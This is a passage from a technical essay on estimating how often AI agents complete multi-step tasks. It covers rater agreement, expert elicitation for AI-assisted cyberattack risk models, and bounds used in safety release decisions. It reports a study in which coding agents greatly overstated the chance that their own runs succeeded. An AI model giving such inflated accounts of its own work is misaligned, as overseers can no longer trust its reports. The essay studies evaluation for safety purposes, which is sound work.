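where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same overall proportions but assigned labels at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa is a similar measure for three or more raters.

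Two studies had almost the same raw agreement but very different agreement after correcting for chance (κ). In *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), a study of agents that diagnose faults in online services, two reviewers checked 500 diagrams of how faults had spread. They agreed on 97.4% of decisions, but each accepted almost 97% of the diagrams, so κ was only 0.59. In *Hippo* (2026), two annotators assessed 200 agent runs and agreed on 97.5%. Their κ was 0.95, which implies that they would have agreed only about half the time by chance.

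A good kappa does not guarantee similar solve-rate estimates. If the lenient expert who credits 90% of continuations credits everything that the strict expert who credits 80% does, the two agree on 90% of continuations, and κ is 0.62. Two experts who each credit 85% can also agree on 90%, with their disagreements split evenly in each direction, and κ is then 0.61. The second pair's estimates are the same on average, but the first pair's differ tenfold after 20 steps. An evaluator therefore also needs to know what share of continuations each expert credits.

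### How often people agree about steps

Several recent studies have measured whether people agree about steps in agents' runs. In most of them, annotators looked for the step where a failed run went wrong. The studies include *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), which covers customer-service and coding agents, *CodeTracer* (2026), which covers coding agents, and *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), in which annotators judged whether each action of a computer-use agent served the user's request.

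| Source | What people labelled | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Actions Go Off-Task* | Whether, and how, a single action was off task | Three | Fleiss' κ = 0.84 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Several features of each failure, including its timing | Two, starting from the same AI draft | κ = 0.78 to 0.94 |
| *TRAJDEBUG* | The critical error | Three | Fleiss' κ = 0.91 on one benchmark, 0.674 on longer, code-heavy runs |
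| Rahman and colleagues | The first mistake | Two | κ = 0.73 |
| *CodeTracer* | Error-critical steps | Two, for a 15% sample | κ = 0.73 |
| Zhang, Feng and colleagues | The root-cause step | 310 pairs of independent labels | 40.3% exact agreement |

The lowest figure comes from the longest runs, which averaged 156 steps. Half of the paired labels were within five steps of each other, but 38.1% were more than 20 steps apart. With so many steps to choose from, chance agreement is rare, so κ would be close to the raw 40%. The annotators were master's and doctoral students in computer science who had practised on 100 runs. Rahman and colleagues used much shorter runs, averaging about 30 steps in the two largest groups, but they also defined the target step differently, so length may not be the only reason for the gap.

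Some of the higher agreement figures come from easier conditions. In *When Actions Go Off-Task*, an experienced annotator removed uninformative steps, such as waiting or clicking on empty areas, before the other three began. An expert making a hybrid estimate has to judge such steps, and definitions of progress differ most on them. Zhao and colleagues had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, draft the labels, which both annotators then checked. Two people who correct the same draft will agree wherever neither changes it, even if the draft is wrong.

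The same concern applies to *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), a widely used set of labelled agent runs. Reviewers changed 5.63% of 444 labelled parts of programming runs and 5.31% of 697 parts of research runs. Deshpande and colleagues took these low figures as evidence of high agreement between annotators. But the reviewers were checking existing labels, and a reviewer may accept a doubtful label that they would not have chosen themselves. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) later found that the annotators had marked related errors in inconsistent places, and that some of their written reasons contradicted the text they had marked.

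Three experts in AI agents spent a total of 84 hours labelling 184 failures for Who&When, a dataset by Zhang, Yin and colleagues. Each expert was uncertain about 15% to 30% of their own labels. They discussed those cases until they all agreed, so the finished dataset shows a consensus they reached only after discussion.

People agree more about whole runs than about steps. Hu and colleagues measured agreement of κ between 0.77 and 0.88 when two annotators judged whether computer-use agents had completed a task. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) also found, in all three of its settings, that an automatic grader and human labels agreed less about how the agent had worked than about whether it had succeeded.

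Difficulty also affects how often experts agree on step labels for written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues recruited experts with doctoral-level mathematical knowledge, required them to pass an exam and gave them reference solutions. Three experts labelled each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. For solutions without an error, the first three experts agreed 95.9% of the time on school maths and 80.1% on the hardest set. For solutions with an error, they agreed on its location 66.7% and 47.8% of the time, respectively.

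Even these figures are too favourable, because Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of all solutions, nearly always because no three of the five experts agreed. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a later benchmark for scientific and logical reasoning, discarded about 15% after a similar process. An evaluator estimating a solve rate can't leave out ambiguous cases as a benchmark can, because the estimate requires a number for every step of the run, including those on which experts cannot agree.

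These results cannot be used directly as error rates for hybrid counts, because finding one mistake in a finished run is a different task from judging ten possible next messages side by side. Seeing the messages together probably makes the expert's task easier, but the expert cannot see how the run ends. Evaluators would need to have two experts count the same continuations to know how closely the experts agree.

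### Agreement on the wrong step

Checking whether labels are accurate requires comparing them with something other than more labels. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured V directly. They took 47 failed runs of a coding agent, rebuilt the exact state of the computer at many points in each run, and restarted the agent from those points, about 331 times per run. If a step damaged the agent's chances, restarts from just after it should succeed less often than restarts from just before it.

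Four AI models from OpenAI marked the first mistake in each run. Shen and colleagues tested 95 of the marked steps by restarting the run at least 16 times from before the step and at least 16 times from after it. The success rate did not fall at 64 of the steps, fell by less than 0.2 at 27, and fell by 0.2 or more at four. A person with a software engineering background labelled 30 of the failed runs under the same rubric. Shen and colleagues could test ten of these labels, and the success rate did not fall at five of the labelled steps.

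Some of these labels may mark real mistakes that the test missed. With 16 restarts on each side, the test would miss a true fall in the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.4 about a third of the time. About a quarter of the AI models' labels also came after the agent had lost almost all chance of success, so even a serious error there could lower it only slightly. But the test would usually have detected large falls, and these were rare.

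Two AI models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, also gave labels that were reliable but not accurate. They chose the same answer for 52 of 57 runs. When each labelled 20 runs three times, Sol gave the same answer every time for 15 runs and Astra for 19, while two older models did so for only five or six. Yet the success rate did not fall at 30 of the 46 steps that each of them marked, and each reported a mistake in eight of ten successful runs. Their agreement with each other and with themselves mostly reflects a similar way of reading the text.

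Shen and colleagues' close reading of four runs suggests why readers miss damaging steps. The agent's chances of success usually fell when it adopted a wrong diagnosis, often while just reading a file. Only 6% of the most damaging steps were edits to the code, but 31% of the AI models' labels were on edits, where the wrong idea became visible. An expert with the same habits would mark harmful reading steps as good and harmless edits as bad, and these errors would not necessarily cancel. In 30 of the 47 runs, no single step accounted for half of the loss, so even a perfect expert could not have divided the steps cleanly into good and bad.

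Research on process reward models, AI models trained to score each step of a solution, also suggests that human labels and success rates measure different things. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared models trained on human labels with models trained on how often a language model reached the right answer when it continued from each step. The model trained on human labels was the best at finding wrong steps and the worst at choosing the best of eight answers. Training on labels based on continuations produced the opposite result.

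Researchers in that field often treat the success of continuations as a noisy measure of a step's correctness. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) explains that a correct step can look wrong if the model is too weak to finish the solution, and a wrong step can look correct if the model repairs it. According to *SCAN* (2025), such labels measure the model's own potential to reach the answer. That is a defect for a maths teacher, but someone estimating an agent's solve rate wants to measure the agent's potential, and human judgements of correctness are a noisy substitute for it.

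### The Angoff method in examinations

People who set pass marks for examinations have relied on such judgements for more than fifty years. In the method that William Angoff described in 1971, each expert on a panel estimates what share of borderline candidates, who are only just good enough to pass, would answer each question correctly. The pass mark is the sum of each expert's estimates, averaged across the panel.

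Impara and Plake (1998), in *Teachers' Ability To Estimate Item Difficulty*, tested whether judges can make such estimates. They asked 26 sixth-grade teachers to predict how their own students, 724 in all, would do on a 50-question science test. The teachers predicted the whole group's results better than the borderline students' results, but were not very accurate about either, even though they knew the students, which should have helped. A year earlier, Impara and Plake had reported that teachers could judge very well which questions were harder, but not what share of students would get them right.

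Later evidence also shows that judges can rank questions moderately well. Hoffman and colleagues (2010) gave judges sample questions of known difficulty as reference points. The average ratings had a reliability of 0.73, and their correlation with the questions' actual difficulty ranged from 0.65 to 0.73. However, correlation doesn't measure leniency, because it would stay the same if a judge raised every estimate by ten percentage points.

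Leniency distorts a pass mark much less than it distorts a solve rate. *Comparing small sample equating with Angoff judgement for linking cut scores*, an examination board's study, points out that averaging across judges before or after adding up the questions makes no difference. The order does matter when the evaluator multiplies the estimates, as the example of random leniency showed. If a judge estimates 0.90 instead of 0.85 on each of 50 questions, the pass mark rises by 2.5 questions, or five percentage points. The same error on each of 50 steps raises the estimated solve rate by a factor of 17.

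The parallel is closest when experts state probabilities without seeing a sample, which the next section covers. In the hybrid, the expert reads ten actual continuations and so doesn't have to guess how often the agent writes a given message, but still has to predict what the agent would do after each one. Teachers found that kind of prediction hard even for children they taught every day, and an evaluator may know a new agent much less well.

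### What rubrics, training and discussion improve

A written rubric can remove disagreement that comes from different definitions. In the earlier example, the three experts would have given the same count if the evaluator had told them how to treat mistyped commands and irrelevant files. Using fewer, broader categories also helps. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026), two people chose among seven detailed labels for 117 robot runs and agreed on 73.5% of them (κ = 0.611). Agreement was higher when the labels were merged into broader groups, and highest with only two groups. The hybrid already uses two categories, but categories this broad hide important differences, such as whether a continuation is promising or barely leaves a solution open.

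Training seems to help less with long runs. Zhang, Feng and colleagues used the practice round to improve how annotators searched the runs and recorded evidence, but annotators still placed the root cause more than 20 steps apart in over a third of pairs. Reference solutions can help experts who are unsure how to solve the problem, which is why Zheng and colleagues provided them. But in a hybrid estimate, a reference solution could make the expert more likely to reject a valid route that differs from it.

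Discussion helps when one expert has noticed something the others can check, such as a deleted file or a misread instruction. It helps less when all the experts are missing the same information. For example, if no one can tell from the text whether the agent will recover from a wrong diagnosis, they may come to agree without any new evidence. A confident or senior expert may also persuade the others to adopt a mistaken standard.

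Suppose the true step rate is 0.9, and two experts estimate it at 0.9 and 0.8. After a discussion, both decide that a second look at a file is not progress and settle on 0.8. They now agree perfectly, but their estimate of the solve rate for a 20-step task is about ten times too low. If the evaluator keeps each expert's first, independent counts, the original disagreement still shows that the estimate is uncertain.

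In the examination-board procedure described in *The influence of performance data on awarders' estimates in Angoff awarding meetings*, judges first make their estimates at home, then meet to discuss the questions and can revise their estimates. They may also see data on how candidates performed, which can correct an error that every judge shares. For agents, the equivalent would be to show experts some continuations from which the evaluator has already measured the agent's success rate.

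## When experts state the step probabilities themselves

An evaluator has to run an agent to count continuations, which is impossible if the agent does not exist yet and may be unsafe or illegal if the task is a real attack. The evaluator can instead describe each step to experts and ask for the probability that it succeeds. The estimate is still a product of step rates, but it now depends on how well the experts can estimate those probabilities without seeing a sample of continuations, and on whether they all understand the question the same way.

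### SaferAI's method

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published a detailed example in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine scenarios in which people use AI in cyberattacks. The success rates are for a person helped by an AI model, not an agent working alone, but the arithmetic would be the same for an agent.

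Analysts divide a scenario into steps, keeping only those where failure would end the whole attempt. They stop dividing when a further split would add more error than it removes. They then estimate each step's success rate without AI, mostly from historical data, and a specialist reviews the estimates. To test this review, the team falsified three of twelve probabilities and the reasons given for them before sending them to one specialist, who objected to all three.

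Experts then estimate how AI would change each rate, using descriptions of about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they imagine a model that completes it more than nine times out of ten but usually fails at anything harder, and they state the probability that the step succeeds with that model's help. They also give the lowest and highest plausible values and their confidence that the true value lies between them. The experts answer alone, discuss each other's reasons and then answer again. This procedure is called the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a variant of the Delphi method that does not require experts to reach a consensus.

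Getting step probabilities from experts takes a lot of work. Barrett and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For a single scenario, each expert had to give 50 estimates (ten quantities at five levels of AI ability), each with a range and a reason, in two rounds. The experts therefore covered only one scenario, and language models simulated experts for the other eight.

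To save effort, the team did not ask how AI would change steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time. This lowers the estimate. If four steps stay at 0.85 when their true success rate with AI is 0.97, the product is too low by a factor of 1.7.

A Bayesian network combines the answers. It is a diagram of events in which arrows show which events depend on which, with a probability for each event given the ones that lead to it. The network multiplies the rates of steps that must all succeed. If success by either of two routes is enough, it uses

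P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B).

If two routes each have a 0.5 probability of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 0.75. This assumes that the routes succeed independently. If the same obstacle blocks both, the true figure is closer to 0.5. The network also omits routes that the analysts did not think of, as Murray, Barrett and colleagues acknowledge. This omission lowers the estimate, as fixed milestones do.

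### Why the question must be conditional

The step rates being multiplied must be conditional, so the question has to include the words "given that all earlier steps succeeded". If an expert ignores the condition and states an overall rate, the product is usually too low.

This happens even if the agent's steps are independent, because the expert is uncertain about the agent. Suppose an expert thinks a new agent has a 20% chance of being strong, passing each step with probability 0.9, and an 80% chance of being weak, passing each with probability 0.1. The expert's probability for any step on its own is 0.26. But an agent that has passed the first step is probably strong, so the expert's probability for the second step should rise to 0.65. After two passes, the probability for the third should be 0.86. If the expert answers 0.26 for all three steps, multiplying the answers gives a solve rate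 of 1.8%, but the expert's beliefs imply 14.7%.

Barrett and colleagues start from the full conditional product but ask experts to condition only on the step immediately before. They argue that this is equivalent because failing any step makes the whole attack fail. The argument works only if passing a step requires having passed all the earlier ones. In the earlier example, where an agent misreads an instruction in half its runs, the agent can pass a step after failing an earlier one. Its chance of passing the first step is 0.5, and its chance of passing each later step, given only that it passed the one before, is 0.82. Over five steps, this gives an estimate of 0.5 × 0.82⁴, or 0.23, while the true solve rate is 0.30. Asking experts to condition on all the earlier steps would remove the error.

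Repeated steps cause another difficulty. Barrett and colleagues ask for one probability that covers every use of a step in the same attack. For a step that must be done three times with a success rate of 0.8, that probability is about 0.51 if the attempts are independent and 0.8 if a method that works once always works again. Experts have to account for this dependence mentally, and Barrett and colleagues admit that doing so may make their estimates worse.

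Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, show how much a misread condition can matter. They repeated SaferAI's expert study with two panels of language models. One question asked how much money victims pay after a successful attack, and the briefing said that 30% of victims pay, with an average of $550,000 among those who do. The human experts gave estimates for victims who pay. In each panel, four of the five simulated experts instead started from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000, the average over all victims. An analyst who then multiplied their estimates by the payment rate would count the 30% twice.

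When Lorenz and Fritz stated the condition explicitly, all ten simulated experts began within 6% of $550,000. In the original version, discussion had made one panel's estimates worse. The only member who had read the question as intended cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after the discussion showed that it was an outlier.

Experts also misread questions. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, describe an earlier SaferAI pilot on a single step. They excluded answers from two experts who had misunderstood the question. Other experts were unsure whether the imagined model could solve a task once or consistently, and how many attempts it had.

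### Dependence formulas from human reliability analysis

Human reliability analysis, which estimates how often people make errors in places such as nuclear power plants, faced the same problem long before AI agents existed. If an analyst multiplies the failure rates of several actions as if the failures were independent, the result can be unrealistically small, because a crew that has misunderstood the situation is likely to fail at the next action too.

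The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook, offers a shortcut. The analyst estimates each action's basic rate, q, and then chooses one of five levels of dependence between neighbouring actions. If the previous action succeeded, the conditional success rate is

q + d(1 − q),

where d depends on the level. In other words, the rate moves a fraction d of the way from q to 1. The same formula gives the chance of failure after a failure, with q as the basic failure rate.

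| Dependence | d | Conditional rate | Value for q = 0.3 | Solve rate for four such steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | q | 0.300 | 0.008 |
| Low | 1/20 | (1 + 19q)/20 | 0.335 | 0.011 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | (1 + 6q)/7 | 0.400 | 0.019 |
| High | 1/2 | (1 + q)/2 | 0.650 | 0.082 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.300 |

For two steps with the same overall rate, d is the correlation between them. In the misreading example, the success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.82 after one passed step, so d is 0.64, which is between high and complete dependence.

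The last column applies the basic rate to the first step and the conditional rate to the other three. With the same basic rates, the solve rate ranges from under 1% to 30% depending on the level of dependence, and choosing high instead of moderate dependence more than quadruples it. But Yang and Park point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the handbook assigned the values of d without supporting evidence.

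The analyst also has to judge which level of dependence applies. The handbook suggests considering whether the same person does both actions, how close together they are and how similar they are. In a European benchmark exercise that Poucet reported in 1989, teams that analysed the same plant tasks reached error probabilities that differed by a factor of ten or more, even when they used the same method. Those differences came from the whole analysis, of which the choice of dependence level was only one part.

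In a newer model from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the analyst works out how one failure would change the circumstances of the next action, for example by leaving less time for it, and then estimates the next action's failure rate in those circumstances. This replaces choosing a level of dependence. Experts who judge AI agents could similarly ask what else must be true of an agent that has passed the first three steps. This is likely to produce a better conditional probability than asking whether dependence is moderate or high.

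### How far experts disagree

In SaferAI's pilot, experts in two groups estimated the chance that a criminal group would succeed at one step with an AI model's help, given a 25% chance without it. When the imagined model could solve only the easiest of five benchmark tasks, all final estimates were between 25.5% and 30%. For the second task, the four experts in one group averaged 41.5% and the three in the other averaged 27.7%.

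Discussion brought estimates closer together within each group but not between the two groups. For the fourth task, estimates in the more pessimistic group (which expected AI to help attackers more) ranged from 40% to 60% before discussion and from 55% to 60% afterwards. Lorenz and Fritz calculate that the two groups' averages differed by 16.6 percentage points over the five tasks. If two panels' estimates differed by about that much on every step of a six-step task, with one giving 0.60 and the other 0.43, the resulting solve rates would be 4.7% and 0.6%.

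The groups were very small, and two experts left halfway through, so the later tasks had only three estimates from one group and two from the other. In the larger study of nine experts, Barrett and colleagues found that the spread of the stated probabilities changed little as the imagined model improved. Experts disagreed much more about quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers.

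Barrett and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group average, as they should if they took their colleagues' views seriously. For each expert, they correlated the width of the range with the distance from the average. The correlations varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts were about as sure of their outlying answers as of their conventional ones. One expert gave a value that was a third of the figure without AI, apparently because they had ignored that figure.

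### Averaging before or after multiplying

Suppose two experts judge a task with three steps. One gives 0.9 for every step and the other gives 0.3. If the evaluator averages their answers at each step, each step's rate is 0.6 and the solve rate is 0.6³, or 0.22. If the evaluator first multiplies each expert's answers, their solve rates are 0.729 and 0.027, and the average is 0.38.

Whether to average or multiply first depends on why the experts disagree. Suppose one of them is right about this agent, and the evaluator can't tell which. Passing the first step is then evidence for the optimist, whose chance of being right rises from 1/2 to 3/4. This raises the pooled probability for the second step from 0.6 to 0.75. After two passes, the pooled probability for the third step is 0.84. The product 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.84 is 0.38, the same as multiplying each expert's probabilities first and then averaging.

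If instead the true rate is 0.6 at every step and the experts err in opposite directions, averaging first gives the right answer. This assumption is reasonable when two experts count the same continuations, which is why averaging their counts at each step made sense in the previous section, but it is less reasonable for stated probabilities. The two groups in the pilot disagreed about whether success on benchmark tasks carries over to real work, and an expert who is wrong about that will probably be wrong in the same direction at every step.

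SaferAI's simulation multiplies the step probabilities before averaging across experts. It picks an expert at random, draws a value for each step from the distributions that describe that expert's answers, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times with different experts. For a given benchmark score, it draws an expert's values for different steps independently, so the estimate is lower when one expert is unsure between two values than when two experts each hold one of them. In a three-step task, for example, one expert torn equally between 0.9 and 0.3 at every step would contribute an average of 0.22, while two experts who each hold one of those values throughout would contribute an average of 0.38.

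Multiplying first also lets the most optimistic expert dominate the average. In the example, 96% of the average comes from the expert who said 0.9. Evaluators should therefore report each expert's solve rate alongside the average.

### Whether benchmark tasks are informative about a step

The lower-estimating group in the pilot objected to the whole approach because they thought that success on the benchmark showed little about success at the step. The benchmark, Cybench, consists of security puzzles from competitions, each with a defined solution, while real operations are messier and require someone to handle many connected problems at once. The other group replied that many criminals have limited technical skills and would benefit greatly from a model that could solve the harder puzzles.

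Murray, Papadatos and colleagues largely accepted the objection. They concluded that building more puzzles of this kind would not help, and that the greatest uncertainty may be about which measurements matter rather than the models' scores. They recommended more direct evidence, such as uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI.

The later study still relies on benchmarks, which Barrett and colleagues defend on practical grounds. They argue that uplift studies are expensive, sometimes impossible to run realistically, and limited to existing models, whereas experts can be asked about a model that nobody has built. They also point to the nuclear industry's long use of expert judgement. These are good reasons to ask experts, but they don't show that a benchmark task helps experts answer accurately. For some steps, such as deceiving a person, neither of the study's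 two benchmarks tests the relevant skill.

The second benchmark, BountyBench, uses real software flaws. Experts' estimates rose more steeply with task difficulty on BountyBench than on Cybench. Realistic tasks might be more informative, but Barrett and colleagues note that the five BountyBench tasks may just cover a wider range of difficulty. An evaluator with access to the agent can avoid much of this problem by testing the agent on the step itself.

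### Conjunction errors and the multiple-stage fallacy

Psychologists have found that people overestimate the chance of a conjunction, an event that requires several things to happen together. In an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel (1973), people could bet on drawing one red marble from a bag in which half were red, or on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag in which 90% were red. Most preferred the seven draws, which had a 48% chance of success. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) asked some professional forecasters for the chance of a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and others for the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group's figure was more than three times as high, although an invasion followed by a break can't be more likely than a break alone.

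These results suggest that an expert who judges a whole task at once will overestimate the solve rate and that multiplying step probabilities would correct this, but the product may instead be too low. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named this the multiple-stage fallacy and gave three reasons for it: people forget to update on the success of earlier stages, they leave out alternative routes to the same result, and they are reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 1. The third reason alone can cause a large error. If an agent passes each of 20 steps with probability 0.99 but an expert never goes above 0.95, the expert's estimate is at most 36%, while the true solve rate is 82%.

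Yudkowsky's best-known example is Nate Silver's 2015 forecast of the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and arrived at roughly 2%, but Trump won the nomination. One surprising result cannot prove that 2% was wrong, and anyone choosing examples afterwards will find forecasts that failed. The experimental evidence for conjunction errors is much stronger than the evidence that multiplied forecasts are generally too low.

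The two claims are compatible, however, because one is about judging the whole task and the other is about judging its steps. Errors in judging steps can also go either way, since people who avoid extreme probabilities underrate steps that are nearly certain and overrate steps that are nearly impossible. Suppose a task has ten easy steps with a true rate of 0.98 and one very hard step with a true rate of 0.01. An expert who gives 0.93 for each easy step and 0.05 for the hard one puts the solve rate at 2.4%, three times the true figure of 0.8%. The estimate is therefore likely to be too low for a chain of many easy steps, but may well be too high for a task with one severe obstacle. It will also be too high if the expert forgets a necessary step.

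Decomposition, or breaking a question into parts, sometimes improves people's estimates and sometimes makes them worse. The textbook *Uncertain Judgements* by Anthony O'Hagan and colleagues cites several studies in which it helped. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) collected 1,078 estimates of unfamiliar quantities from 280 people. Breaking a question into factors to multiply made answers more accurate when the quantity was extreme and people were very uncertain about it, but often made them less accurate for other questions. A tiny solve rate is extreme and uncertain, which favours decomposition, but these experiments tested estimates of quantities rather than chains of conditional probabilities, so they don't settle whether it would help here.

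Murray, Barrett and colleagues see disadvantages in dividing a task too finely. Narrow questions are easier to answer and to match with a benchmark, but experts may imagine different ways of doing each small step, and their combined answers then don't describe a coherent attempt. A broad question lets an expert allow for routes that the analysts missed. If experts agree on every step but disagree about the whole task, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, and publishing only the product of the step probabilities would hide that disagreement.

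### Language models as estimators

Language models can produce thousands of estimates cheaply, and SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5 with five invented expert profiles for most of its scenarios. On the one scenario that human experts had also judged, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human figures on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower than the human ones. Even a steady 6% difference in the probabilities would compound over many steps, as an expert's leniency does. Overall, the human experts predicted much larger increases in damage than the model did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

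Agreement with people is weak evidence of accuracy when nobody knows the right answer, so Lorenz and Fritz also tested models on known results. They hid one AI agent's score on a security benchmark, showed a panel of simulated experts the other agents' scores, and asked for the missing one. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on three benchmarks, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the mean of the other scores.

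Most of this accuracy depended on the reference scores and the agents' names. When the models estimated Cybench scores without seeing any other scores, their errors rose to 18.9 and 13.4 points. With the names hidden, their estimates were barely or negatively related to the true scores. The simulated experts' ranges were also too narrow, containing the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. These were average scores over at least 40 tasks, which are easier to predict than an agent's chance of completing a single step.

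A panel of simulated experts is also less varied than it looks. On SaferAI's questions, first-round estimates from different profiles on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points, while those from the same profile on different models differed by 4.8. Discussion reduced the first difference to 0.5 but the second only to 4.4. To get a realistic idea of the uncertainty, an evaluator should therefore use several models and keep their first-round answers.

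Models do much worse when they judge their own work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 100 programming tasks. They asked another agent, built on the same model, to estimate the probability of success both partway through each run and afterwards.

| Model | Actual success | Estimate a quarter of the way through | Estimate three quarters of the way through | Estimate after the run |
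|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 67% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 17% | 61% |

All three were far too confident after the run. Using 0.73 instead of 0.35 for each of three steps would make the estimated solve rate nine times too high. The estimates fell during the run, but by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones, so the drop did little to distinguish them.

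Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs lowered its probability estimates. For GPT-5.2 Codex, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual success fell from 42 to 30 percentage points. Adjusting the ordinary estimates to fit the known results reduced the gap to one point, but this kind of adjustment corrects only the general level of the estimates and does not change how the runs are ranked. The ordinary estimates gave a successful run a higher probability than a failed one only 58% of the time, little better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

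## From an estimate to an upper bound

Before releasing an agent, a developer needs to know how high its solve rate could plausibly be, which calls for an upper bound rather than a best estimate. But a method that underestimates the solve rate usually gives an upper bound that is too low as well.

Suppose a developer will accept a 1% risk that an agent completes a dangerous task at least once in 100 runs. The solve rate can then be at most about one in 10,000. If the developer estimates the rate at one in 10,000 and the estimate is ten times too low, the true risk is nearly 10%. An estimate that was ten times too high would only lead to extra tests or safeguards.

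Under the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin should allow for weaknesses in the assessment, such as tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, and for how accurate similar assessments have been. Milestone bounds would need a wide margin by this standard, because seven of the ten in Højmark and colleagues' experiment were below the rate measured by outcome grading.

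### Credible bounds and confidence bounds

A credible bound comes from a Bayesian calculation like the one for step rates. Given the prior and the results, the true rate has a probability of, say, 97.5% of being below the bound. With a confidence bound, if the evaluator repeated the whole experiment many times, at most 2.5% of the bounds would be below the true rate, whatever that rate is. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that people commonly read confidence intervals as if they were credible intervals.

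The difference can be large in small samples. The table shows the bounds for a single step after an agent has failed all ten attempts at it.

| Method | 97.5% upper bound on the step rate |
|---|---|
| Confidence bound | 30.8% |
| Credible bound, uniform prior | 28.5% |
| Credible bound, prior of 1/50 (used in the hybrid) | 2.0% |

The hybrid's weak prior leads to overconfidence here, as it does after ten successes in ten attempts. The calculation is correct given the prior, under which most steps are either nearly impossible or nearly certain. For a collection of steps like that, the bound would be right 97.5% of the time, but the evaluator has no particular reason to think an agent's steps are like that.

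Some credible bounds are more reliable than this. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* measured how often several kinds of interval contained the true value. In small samples, only Bayesian credible intervals and Wilson intervals, a standard type of confidence interval, did so about as often as stated. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends Wilson intervals for pass-or-fail results. For a safety decision, a confidence bound has the advantage that its error rate does not depend on a prior.

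### What the interval leaves out

Both kinds of bound account for chance variation in the sample, but not for an expert's miscounts or for ways the agent can solve the task that the product leaves out. *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods*, the post that proposed the hybrid, suggests calculating an upper estimate from the step counts with the same Bayesian method as for milestones, so the hybrid's bound has the same limitations.

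More data can even make such a bound worse. Suppose an expert credits eight of ten continuations at each of 20 steps. With the hybrid's prior, the 97.5% credible bound on the solve rate is about 3.4%. If the expert instead reads 1,000 continuations per step and credits 800, the bound falls to 1.3%. But if the agent gets back on track after a quarter of the rejected continuations, its true solve rate is 3.9%, as calculated earlier. The larger sample moves the bound further below the true rate because it makes the estimate more precise without accounting for these recoveries.

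Raising the confidence level widens an interval only to allow for more sampling error, so it cannot correct for unrepresentative start states. Højmark and colleagues saw this with milestones. In the agent script task, 100 later runs all started from seven poor transcripts, and even a 99.99% interval did not contain the measured rate.

Other capability measurements have similar problems. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) considers errors in the estimated time that people need for each task. One approach suggests that correcting these errors could lower the task length at which frontier models succeed half the time by about 30%, but METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. Running the models more times would not reduce this uncertainty.

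Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the same distinction for safety tests in general. An evaluation needs enough trials, and an interval addresses only that requirement. The test conditions must also represent real use, and good results must reflect a lasting property of the model rather than familiarity with the test.

### How much a record of failures can show

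Kaur also calculates how much evidence a test provides when nothing dangerous happens. Suppose a model produces harmful output either once in 100 prompts or half as often. If 520 prompts produce no harm, the odds in favour of the higher rate fall by a factor of about 14. If the rates are instead one in 1,000 and half that, the same result lowers the odds by only about a quarter. When the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 harmless responses cannot halve the odds.

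Dividing a task into milestones seems to avoid this problem, because a few failures at each milestone can imply a tiny solve rate for the whole task. From ten failures at each of the four milestones in the "Implement paper" task, Phuong and colleagues reported a 97.5% credible upper bound of less than one in 2,700 on the chance that a single run succeeds. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues asked what the same failures would imply about an agent that keeps trying.

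### Attempt budgets and reset rules

Their model has a fixed sequence of mandatory milestones and a budget of B attempts. An attempt is one try at one milestone, not a run through the whole task. A reset rule determines how much progress a failure erases. Under full reset, any failure sends the agent back to the beginning. Under full retention, the agent keeps every milestone it has passed and loses only the attempt. Checkpoints that save progress at some milestones fall in between.

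If the agent passes each of k milestones with the same small probability p, its chance of completing the task within a large budget is approximately

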